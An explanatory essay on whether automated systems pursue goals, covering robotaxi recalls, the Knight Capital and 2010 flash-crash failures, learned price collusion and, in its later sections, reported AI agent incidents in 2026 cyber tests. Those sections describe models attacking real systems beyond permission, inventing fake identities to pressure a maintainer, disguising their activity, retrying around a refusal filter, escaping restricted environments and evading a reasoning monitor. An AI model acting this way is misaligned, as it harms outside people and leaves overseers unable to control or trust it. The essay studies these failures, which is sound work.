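People who share the road with self-driving cars have to predict what they will do without knowing the code. A cyclist who sees a robotaxi signal and edge towards her lane can reasonably assume that it wants to merge and will wait for a gap. If another car closes the gap, she can expect the robotaxi to look for the next one. Driving software makes similar assumptions about other road users. Uber's system assigned them goals and used those goals to predict their paths, a crude form of the intentional stance. This approach failed in Tempe partly because the system assigned the goal of following the lane to someone who was crossing the road.

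Waymo used similar language to explain a fault in its own cars. In the autumn of 2025, some of the cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights but drove on before the lights went off. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, traces this to a feature that keeps the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After an update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, it sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way and "reasoned that it should proceed".

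A goal and a mistaken belief explain why a car would stop correctly and then leave, which might otherwise look like a random fault. This explanation can be tested, because if it is right, a car that is clearly not in the bus's way should stay where it is. The cars stopped for the bus, so their software, unlike Uber's in Tempe, had recognised what mattered, but it then gave priority to the wrong aim.

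The fault affected all 3,067 cars with that software. Waymo changed the priority and finished updating them on 17 November 2025. But a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy, because most of the incidents had happened after it was in place (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Either the remedy did not work as intended or the mistaken priority was not the only cause.

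A planner that minimises a cost function may be a weak agent, so it is hard to claim that self-driving vehicles are not agents at all. Unlike the thermostat, a planner that calculates the results of each manoeuvre can pass Kenton and colleagues' test, because it adapts when its actions would have different effects. If it receives data showing that the road is icy, it calculates that the car will take longer to stop and brakes earlier, even though nobody has changed its rule for choosing. If a barrier blocks the lane, it finds a way round.

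Such an agent is weak because it usually plans only seconds ahead and chooses only how to steer, brake and accelerate. Omohundro's argument that a machine will resist being switched off applies only to a planner that can consider ways to prevent the shutdown. Uber's operator could take control by braking or turning the wheel, and the planner had no manoeuvre that could stop her.

Calling the car a weak agent doesn't change the explanation of the Tempe crash, since agents can malfunction too. The car kept to its lane and slowed slightly for a planned right turn because of its goal, but it hit the woman because of lost path histories and delayed braking. People who call such crashes malfunctions can therefore accept that the car has goals, as long as they deny that those goals explain the harm.

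### The safety record in late 2026

These failures are rare for the distance the cars have driven. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death over the same distance in the same areas, while its cars had about three. Its cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an estimated 93 for human drivers.

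Those are the company's own comparisons, but independent research also favours the cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that this rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower overall, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

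The comparison has limits. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for better federal monitoring of automated vehicles. A good average can also hide particular weaknesses. In 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. It recalled the software again after 13 incidents involving construction zones. According to Curry's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (2026), the company kept the cars off freeways until it had updated them.

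Federal investigators are also looking into a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA, Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. The NTSB is separately investigating school-bus incidents in Austin, where the school district documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

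Crash rates exclude harms that occur without a crash, such as the delay to the blocked ambulance in San Francisco.

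## Automated trading

Trading programs differ from one another far more than self-driving cars do. Some only follow fixed rules, while others learn how to make money by trial and error, so describing them as having intentions helps explain only some of their failures.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because old software kept trading after it had completed its task. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, traced the fault to 2003 in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

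Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, called Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in the router. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code without checking whether Power Peg still worked. If Power Peg had run after that, it would have kept sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

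In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's old switch to turn it on. A technician installed the new code on seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, customers' orders turned on the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg sent out one order after another without registering that any had gone through. Another part of Knight's system recorded the completed trades but did not pass that information to the router. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

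The missing counter explains why the router kept sending orders. Saying that the router wanted to complete its customers' orders and believed that none of them was complete adds nothing to this explanation, and it is misleading. A trader with that aim and that belief would have become suspicious after a few thousand attempts or tried another approach, but the router only repeated itself.

Knight's staff needed to understand the mechanism, but at first they misunderstood it and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Incoming orders then turned on Power Peg on those servers too. Staff had also missed a warning before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". The system did not present the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages.

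### The crash of 6 May 2010

Two years earlier, trading programs caused much wider disruption even though they were working as designed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of the findings from a joint investigation by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

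Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2.32 pm a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, to protect its shares against further falls. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that set its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, when the company had combined human traders with programs that took price into account, the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

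Heavy trading usually means that a seller can find buyers, but volume also rises when the same contracts change hands repeatedly. If volume doubled from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the program doubled its sales from 1,800 to 3,600, whether or not anyone new wanted to buy.

The program's own sales could also increase the volume. In a simplified model, other people trade B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to m trades in all as fast traders pass it on. The program's sales per minute, s, then settle where

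s = 0.09(B + ms), which gives s = 0.09B/(1 − 0.09m).

With B at 20,000, the program's sales level off at about 2,000 contracts a minute if m is 1, about 3,300 if m is 5, and 18,000 if m is 10. If m is above about 11, sales per minute keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell.

The fast traders that day were high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much for long. They bought some of the first contracts, then began to sell them, largely to each other. In 14 seconds shortly after 2.45 pm, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Despite this heavy trading, offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

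The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many firms had set their programs to stop trading after a sharp price move so staff could check for errors. This was prudent for each firm, but when many stopped at once, hardly any buyers remained. Some shares sold for a cent each because the only offers to buy were placeholders that firms had posted to meet a rule that they must always quote a price. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

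Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the records of more than 15,000 accounts that traded E-minis on the day of the crash and classed 16 of them as high-frequency traders. These 16 sold off their holdings at about the same rate as on the three days before, roughly 0.5% every second. The researchers conclude that the 16 did not cause the crash, but that their usual way of trading, which had done little harm in a calm market, made it worse because they took the last offers to buy ahead of slower traders.

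Talk of goals fits these programs better than Knight's router. Someone who assumed that a fast trader's program had the goal of avoiding large holdings could have predicted that it would soon sell what it had bought. But none of the programs' goals included a crash. The selling program even harmed its owner, since it sold about 35,000 contracts while prices fell and the other 40,000 in the few minutes after they hit bottom. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, the economist Bart Zhou Yueshen puts the cost to the seller at between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. The crash was close to what Perrow called a normal accident, because the harm came from how the parts interacted.

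### The dispute over the cause

The official explanation had critics from the start. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that the press identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, which replied that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that Eric Hunsader, whose firm Nanex runs a market data service, instead blamed a trader who had bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds. He said the sales set off more price updates than some systems could process. Yueshen and Albert Menkveld found that prices for the same shares had drifted apart on different exchanges just before the crash, as though the traders who normally keep them in line had stopped. Yueshen writes that the true cause is still not understood.

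In 2015 the American authorities added a human suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home in west London. They charged him with *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. One of his programs typically placed five large sell orders a little above the market price. Whenever the price moved, the program moved the orders too, usually within half a second, so that hardly anyone could accept them. Other traders saw what looked like a large supply and lowered their prices, so Sarao could buy cheaply.

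The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) records that he used this program about 14 times on the day of the crash. While it was running, its orders made up on average over 20% of all sell orders. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to one count of spoofing, committed in 2014, but the facts he admitted do not include causing the crash. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he helped the government identify other cheats, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

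Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, think it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash. They studied every order in the E-mini market, millisecond by millisecond, and found that an imbalance of orders far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. Their data fit the regulators' original account. They add that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. They cannot rule out that some trading programs reacted to his distant orders, because nobody outside the firms that ran those programs knows how they worked.

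Sarao clearly meant to deceive, and he did it for money, not out of malevolence. But his intention explains the false orders much better than it explains the crash. He used the same program more than 3,600 times over several years, including on the two days before the crash, and the market did not collapse each time. Even if his orders helped to cause the crash, any explanation of why they had such an effect must still include the state of the market that afternoon.

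### Programs that learn to keep prices high

A program that learns how to make money comes closer to being an agent. Economists have found that such programs can keep prices high together, as a cartel does, without being told to or exchanging messages.

A cartel lasts only if its members expect to lose by cheating. Suppose two shops each earn 10 points a week when both charge high prices and 6 when both charge low ones. A shop that undercuts the other earns 15 for one week. If the other shop responds with low prices, both earn 6 a week until the price war ends. The cheating shop therefore gains 5 points at first, then loses 4 in each week of the war. If each week counts 5% less than the one before, a one-week war loses it 3.8 points, so it still gains overall by cheating. It would lose overall in a two-week war, which takes away about 7.4 points.

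Many of the experiments use a method called *Q-learning*. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation, such as the prices both shops charged last week, and a column for each price it could charge now. Each entry estimates the long-run profit from that choice. The program usually picks the highest entry in the row but sometimes picks at random, in order to explore. After each round it replaces the entry it used, Q, with

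(1 − α)Q + α(π + ρM).

Here π is the profit the program has just made, M is the highest entry in the row for the new situation, α is the speed of learning and ρ is the weight on the future. With α at 0.01 and ρ at 0.95, an entry of 100 rises to 100.125 if the choice earned 8 and the highest entry in the next row is 110. The table has no entry for an agreement or for effects on customers. But because M depends on what follows a choice, the program can learn that undercutting leads to rows where profits are low.

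*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which Calvano and colleagues let programs of this kind compete in a simulated market with only a few sellers. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts. The punishments were temporary, and prices then gradually climbed back.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, moved the experiment to a simulated financial market. In each round, two Q-learning programs receive an asset's end-of-round value in advance, and each chooses how much to trade. If the asset is worth 10 and costs 8, a buyer gains 2 on each unit, but heavy buying pushes up the price and leaves less profit for both. Their combined profit is highest if both trade cautiously, though either could earn more for one round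 by trading heavily. A third trader buys and sells at random, which makes it harder to tell from the price what the two programs have done.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each experiment. Across a wide range of conditions, the programs earned more than they would have in competition, and prices reflected less of the information the programs had. This happened in two ways.

When there was little random trading, a sharp price move was a reliable sign that someone had traded heavily. The programs learned to trade cautiously after small moves and heavily after sharp ones, so a program that traded heavily while the others were cautious started a period of competition that cost it money.

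When there was a lot of random trading, the programs could no longer detect cheating from the price, so this mechanism broke down. Profits often stayed high anyway because of a flaw in how the programs learned. If a program trades heavily and random trades happen to move the price against it, it makes a large loss and lowers its estimate of the profit from heavy trading. It then rarely trades heavily again, so the estimate stays too low. If random trades move the price in its favour, the estimate rises too far, but the program keeps trading heavily and soon corrects it. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, and both programs end up trading too cautiously. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

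One of their results helps to show where talk of goals is justified. Making the programs value future profits more strengthened collusion through punishment, as it should if the programs hold back to avoid being punished. It hardly changed collusion through the learning flaw. Collusion through punishment is a weak form of indifference to other traders' losses. Collusion through the learning flaw is closer to a malfunction, since each program could earn more for a while by trading heavily and fails to do so only because its table is wrong.

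### Doubts about learned collusion

The most practical objection is that the programs learn very slowly. Those in Dou and colleagues' experiments needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round a second, that is between about eight months and nearly 1,600 years of continuous trading. The economist Hao Yang, who discussed the paper at a workshop, doubted that firms train their programs for so long or have enough data to do it. In his slides on *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang (2025) adds that market conditions change during training. Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train programs in simulated markets, where rounds can be run quickly. But a firm's simulation is unlikely to contain its rivals' real programs, so what a program learned there might not work against them.

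Newer methods learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, reports that one such method can reach high prices within 50,000 rounds. That would take about five weeks if a seller changed its price every minute, but 137 years if it changed its price once a day.

It is also uncertain how often the punishments are real. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, notes that a price cut that looks like punishment may simply be the most profitable reply at that moment. It also finds that profits shrink when the programs can choose among more finely spaced prices. In Frick's experiments, the learned punishments were strong enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable in only 36% of simulations. In each of the others, the programs might have charged high prices, but at least one could have profited from such a cut and had not learned to make it.

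Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. He has a point about ordinary usage, and the learning flaw might not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' stricter definition either. But the other traders lose money whatever one calls it. In Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein explains that when a market has little random trading, the profits come mainly from investors who ignore news, such as some small investors who trade on price patterns. When there is a lot of random trading, the profits come mainly from the people who trade randomly.

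Unlike a Q-learning program, which works from a table of numbers, a language model can describe its collusion, object to it and still take part. The AI company Anthropic reports that one of its models, Claude Fable 5, rationalised taking part in price-fixing in a business test, although it had previously called the practice unethical. The model's stated reasons may not have caused its behaviour, but it evidently had the information it needed to refuse.

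Unlike Q-learning programs, language models also respond to words. In simulated auctions described in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, models acting as sellers tended to collude more when they could message each other, and instructions about oversight or urgency changed what they did. Both a designer's instructions and a rival's messages can therefore influence a model's behavior.

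### Official warnings

Officials have worried mostly that many AI traders will do the same thing at the same time. In the Wharton interview, Dou and Goldstein recall that the SEC and the staff of a US Senate committee, in a 2024 report on hedge funds, warned of both herding and market manipulation. Firms that build their programs on the same underlying models may all sell at once, much as Waymo's cars all requested help at once. This matters because, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a market of naive traders can produce sensible prices only if their mistakes are independent and so tend to cancel out.

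In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, also warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and so amplify a shock. It added that a trading program might learn that it makes more money when markets are under stress, and then act to make stress more likely.

The warning about herding doesn't depend on agents, since programs that follow fixed rules can herd. A program that provoked a crisis for profit would intend the crisis as a means, but it would be indifferent rather than malevolent. The experiments on collusion make such a program somewhat more plausible, because the programs in them also found a harmful strategy that nobody had given them. But those programs only had to choose how much to trade, and they had millions of rounds to learn. Crises are rare and expensive to start, so a program that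 learned only by trial and error would have few chances to discover that they are profitable. A program that could plan, or learn from accounts of past crashes, would not need to discover it that way.

Goldstein thinks officials have focused too much on whether programs are alike and too little on how they affect each other. In experiments he ran with colleagues, similarity made collusion easier but was not necessary for it.

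### Limits that ignore motives

Some safeguards require no theory of a program's intentions. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like duplicates. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to the router. Its positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the trading almost at once. A simple comparison of orders entering and leaving the router would also have exposed the fault. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

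Circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp price move, are just as blunt. In the 2010 crash, one automatically stopped E-mini trading on the Chicago exchange for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise. Individual firms had made matters worse that afternoon by pausing their own trading, which removed buyers while sellers carried on. The exchange's pause stopped both at once and gave buyers time to return.

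The pause may not have been the only cause of the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some trades had been reaching the market later and later, and that the recovery also began just after the system started to label these reports as delayed. Traders may have come back because they could trust the data again. Still, Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by an orderly reopening. Regulators quickly extended the idea to large companies' shares. From June 2010, trading in such a share stopped for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. Exchanges later replaced this rule with moving price limits that block trades at extreme prices.

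These safeguards are weaker against a program that searches for ways around them. Power Peg would have hit a limit on its orders, but a program that had learned to make money might split its trades among several brokers to stay below each one's limit.

Circuit breakers also don't prevent learned collusion, because sharp price moves trigger them and collusion keeps trading calm. Competition law offers little protection either, because it relies mainly on evidence of communication or shared intent, and these programs can collude without either. Regulators could instead change the conditions in which collusion develops. Dou and colleagues found that it weakened as the number of competing informed traders rose, and Goldstein suggests that regulators could address the concentration of AI technology and data among a few firms.

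## How current AI models fail: wrong goals, recklessness or incoherence

Knight's router repeated the same mistake millions of times, but a language model may do the same task well once and badly the next time. If its failures differ from one attempt to the next, they look like accidents, but if it always fails in the same way, it may be pursuing a wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. The title comes from co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's theory that the more intelligent something is, the less well any single goal explains its behaviour.

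### Bias and variance

The researchers put the same question to a model many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error across all the questions that comes from variance. It ranges from zero, when the model makes the same mistakes every time, to one, when all of its error comes from inconsistency.

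Suppose two models each answer ten yes-or-no questions many times, and both are wrong 40% of the time. Model A always gets the same four questions wrong. Model B errs at random on 40% of its tries on each question. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0 on four questions, 1 on six | 0.6 on all ten |
| Bias², added up | 4 × 1 = 4 | 10 × 0.16 = 1.6 |
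| Variance, added up | 0 | 10 × 0.24 = 2.4 |
| Total error | 4 | 4 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 60% |

Model B doesn't reach 100% because its average also falls short of the right answer. Taking the majority answer from 101 tries would cut model B's error rate from 40% to about 2% but wouldn't reduce model A's.

### What the study found

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included hard science questions, general knowledge questions and repairs to real software, which automatic tests scored. The models also answered questions about safety. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently on nearly every try.

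The clearest result was that, on every kind of task, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from inconsistency. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the study also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were much less consistent, though about as accurate on average.

This doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A model may reason longer because it is already confused. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in all except Sonnet 4.

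Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

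The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. They point out that a language model has to be trained to act as if it pursues a goal, and that small deviations add up over a long task unless something corrects them. Averaging many answers is one way to correct them, but an agent acting in the world often can't go back and try again.

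Newer models have since surpassed all of these. They work on a single task for many hours and can often correct themselves by running a program and trying something else when it fails. The trend towards inconsistency on long tasks may or may not hold for them.

### What inconsistent answers reveal about goals

A model's error-incoherence can rise even as the model improves. If bias² falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.20 to 0.08, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, although total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10.

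A more serious objection is that inconsistent test answers may be weak evidence about goals. An exam candidate who badly wants to pass still guesses when she doesn't know the answer, and her guesses vary. The variation comes from a lack of knowledge, and an examiner can't infer from it what she would do with a company's bank account.

An agent can also pursue one goal in many ways. Suppose a saboteur has to repair a program with ten features, and on each try secretly breaks one of them at random. Each feature works on 90% of tries, so its bias² is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09. The saboteur's error-incoherence is 90%, even though it had the same goal every time. The waterworks controller with the stuck sensor has no goal, but it scores zero because it shuts the valve at every high reading. The measure is good at detecting whether outcomes repeat, but that is not a reliable sign of whether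 a system has a goal.

Bias can arise because a model has failed to learn what its training rewarded, or because the training rewarded the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks probably involved little of the second problem, and they worry that where it does occur, it would come to dominate as models improve. This is a large limitation, because the second problem is the one that worries Russell and others who fear indifferent machines. A fairer test of that fear would give a model a task it can't complete by permitted means and see what it does to succeed, as several organisations did by accident in 2026.

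### The cyber-test incidents

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack by having agents find a hidden piece of data, called a flag, on a simulated network. In July 2026 it deliberately ran one set of these exercises with the internet open and the usual filters against hacking switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Mythos 5 actions came from nine of that model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

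In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

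This deception was intentional in the behavioural sense that Ward and colleagues use. The fake identities served only to mislead the maintainer, and the agent would have had no reason to create them if the maintainer had been certain to accept the code anyway. But the deception was a means of finding the flag. AISI calls it a by-product of pursuing the task, and notes that nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or not to. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This only partly explains the behaviour, because the agent sometimes did the same thing when it had the instructions it needed.

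Four of Anthropic's models similarly got into real outside systems during its own tests. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often described the internet as part of the simulation. On that account, the models made an honest mistake, and whoever had set up the network was at fault.

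In September Anthropic withdrew that description and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said. It now diagnosed biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could do harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight.

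### Replaying the incidents

Investigators can rerun an AI model's actions with one fact changed, which they can't do with a human crime. Anthropic's researchers restarted the models at chosen points in the incident records, changed the models' input and observed what they did next. In replays that ran for several steps, another model simulated the network's replies.

Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet when nothing it was doing depended on the answer. Fresh copies of the model, shown the evidence from its incident one piece at a time, judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the systems as real for only 1% of its actions. Replays of the incident then tested what would make the model stop.

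| What the researchers changed | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the target was real, as it was about to commit to its plan | Said that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went outside the test about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Stated outright that the target was live on the public internet | Never took its original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays |
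| Reminded it of the limits of the task immediately before its next step | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| Gave the same reminder three steps earlier | Stopped in 40% of replays |
| Gave no reminder | Never stopped |

Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently. It came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and it identified the company as real but assumed that the exercise covered it. In replays, it touched the company's systems about 69% of the time. Further evidence that the company was real didn't change that rate, but a notice that access was forbidden cut it to about 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

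An unreleased research model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. This may have been luck, because when researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times because its target had become unreachable. It attacked an outside system only after a fault in Anthropic's software kept it from quitting.

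Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI ran similar experiments on the attempt to deceive the maintainer in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They edited the notes that the model carried forward from earlier in its task. Each edit added information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about what it was doing.

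After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 edits in place, it still went on with the attack in every replay. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 replays. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that attacking would do harm. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

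Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. It cited a file for an AI coding assistant in the project, though many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that because the exercise must have a solution, its designers must control the maintainer, but this assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. In 12% of its answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were fake. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured carrying on. Mere stupidity would have produced some mistakes that favoured stopping, and less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors.

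### How common the behaviour is

One episode is little evidence of how often a model would do such a thing, so Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits, and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In a different set of tasks, unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to escape its restricted environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

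Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios modelled on the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and no other model did so in more than 8%.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Anthropic's simulations used a second AI that actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, and few users give an agent an impossible hacking task with the filters off. In addition, the models took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning treated the surroundings, or at least the people in them, as fake, which they were. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

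The low rates for newer models may be misleadingly low. Those models suspected far more often that they were being tested, and may have behaved better as a result. AISI's researchers say they can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

### Which kind of failure this was

The first of the waterworks tests is how a machine responds when its route is blocked. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a filter that refuses dangerous actions and tells the agent why. The filter would have refused 66% of the model's actions, and in a limited number of replays Mythos 5 often tried to get round it with a slightly different action. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in AISI's scenarios, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. A controller with a stuck sensor doesn't reason about obstacles or look for ways round them. The faulty network connection that gave Mythos 5 its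 opportunity can fairly be called a malfunction. But malfunction is a poor description of what the model did next, which is much easier to predict from the goal of finding the flag than from any list of fixed rules.

Malevolence doesn't explain this behavior any better. A malevolent system would have preferred real victims, but once Mythos 5 knew for certain that its target was real, it dropped that route and sometimes looked for a simulated target. The evidence from the research model is even clearer. An agent that wanted to do harm would have had no use for a command that let it end a task without penalty once the task had become impossible. When the researchers offered the model such a command, it used the command every time within four steps of finding that its original target was gone.

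It is harder to choose between indifference and recklessness. In the formula G + wH, a model that isn't sure whether its victims are real should multiply the harm by the probability p that they are. It then goes ahead if

gain > w × p × harm.

Suppose finding the flag is worth 10 points, the attack would do 100 points of harm to a real victim, and the model gives people half as much weight as its own task (w = 0.5). It should then hold back whenever p is above 20%. At one point in the replays, researchers asked Mythos 5 for this probability, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead at all, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%. With p that low, the model in this example would still attack. Biased reasoning can therefore lead a model that cares about people to act as if it didn't.

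If that fully explained Mythos 5's behavior, though, better evidence should have changed what it did, and evidence short of an outright statement did not. Signs that the target was real made it say far more often that the target might be real, but did not make it more cautious. Either its statements were a poor guide to the p it acted on, or it gave people very little weight. The effect of the outright statement suggests that the weight was not zero, but an indifferent agent might also have left a real machine alone if it concluded that the flag could not be there.

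"Reckless" best describes Mythos 5's conduct, since the model repeatedly raised the possibility of serious harm and went ahead. Most people would also call a driver reckless if, because he was late, he told himself that the road was probably closed to pedestrians. Opus 4.7's conduct was closer to negligence. It recognized that the company was real but questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers pressed it to say who had given permission, it always conceded that no one had. The early version of Opus 4.6 considered only once, briefly, that it might be attacking outsiders and never questioned whether it had permission, but it had at least tried to stop.

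The models in these cases were still coherent enough to do harm. In Anthropic's incident, Mythos 5 held to one plan for well over a thousand actions, but its answers to questions about harm did not match its actions. Counting right and wrong answers would miss this kind of inconsistency, which matters more for safety because developers often rely on asking models what they would do.

Anthropic has an automatic monitor that checks a model's reasoning and actions afterwards for serious misconduct. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, apparently because talk of a simulation in the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify them as acceptable. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

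### Objections to the language of motives

Some researchers think words such as "motivated reasoning" are too strong. In 2025, before these incidents, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI criticised research on AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compares this research with attempts half a century ago to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers gave great weight to striking episodes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Later analysis of another chimpanzee, Nim, suggested that he had mostly been copying his teachers.

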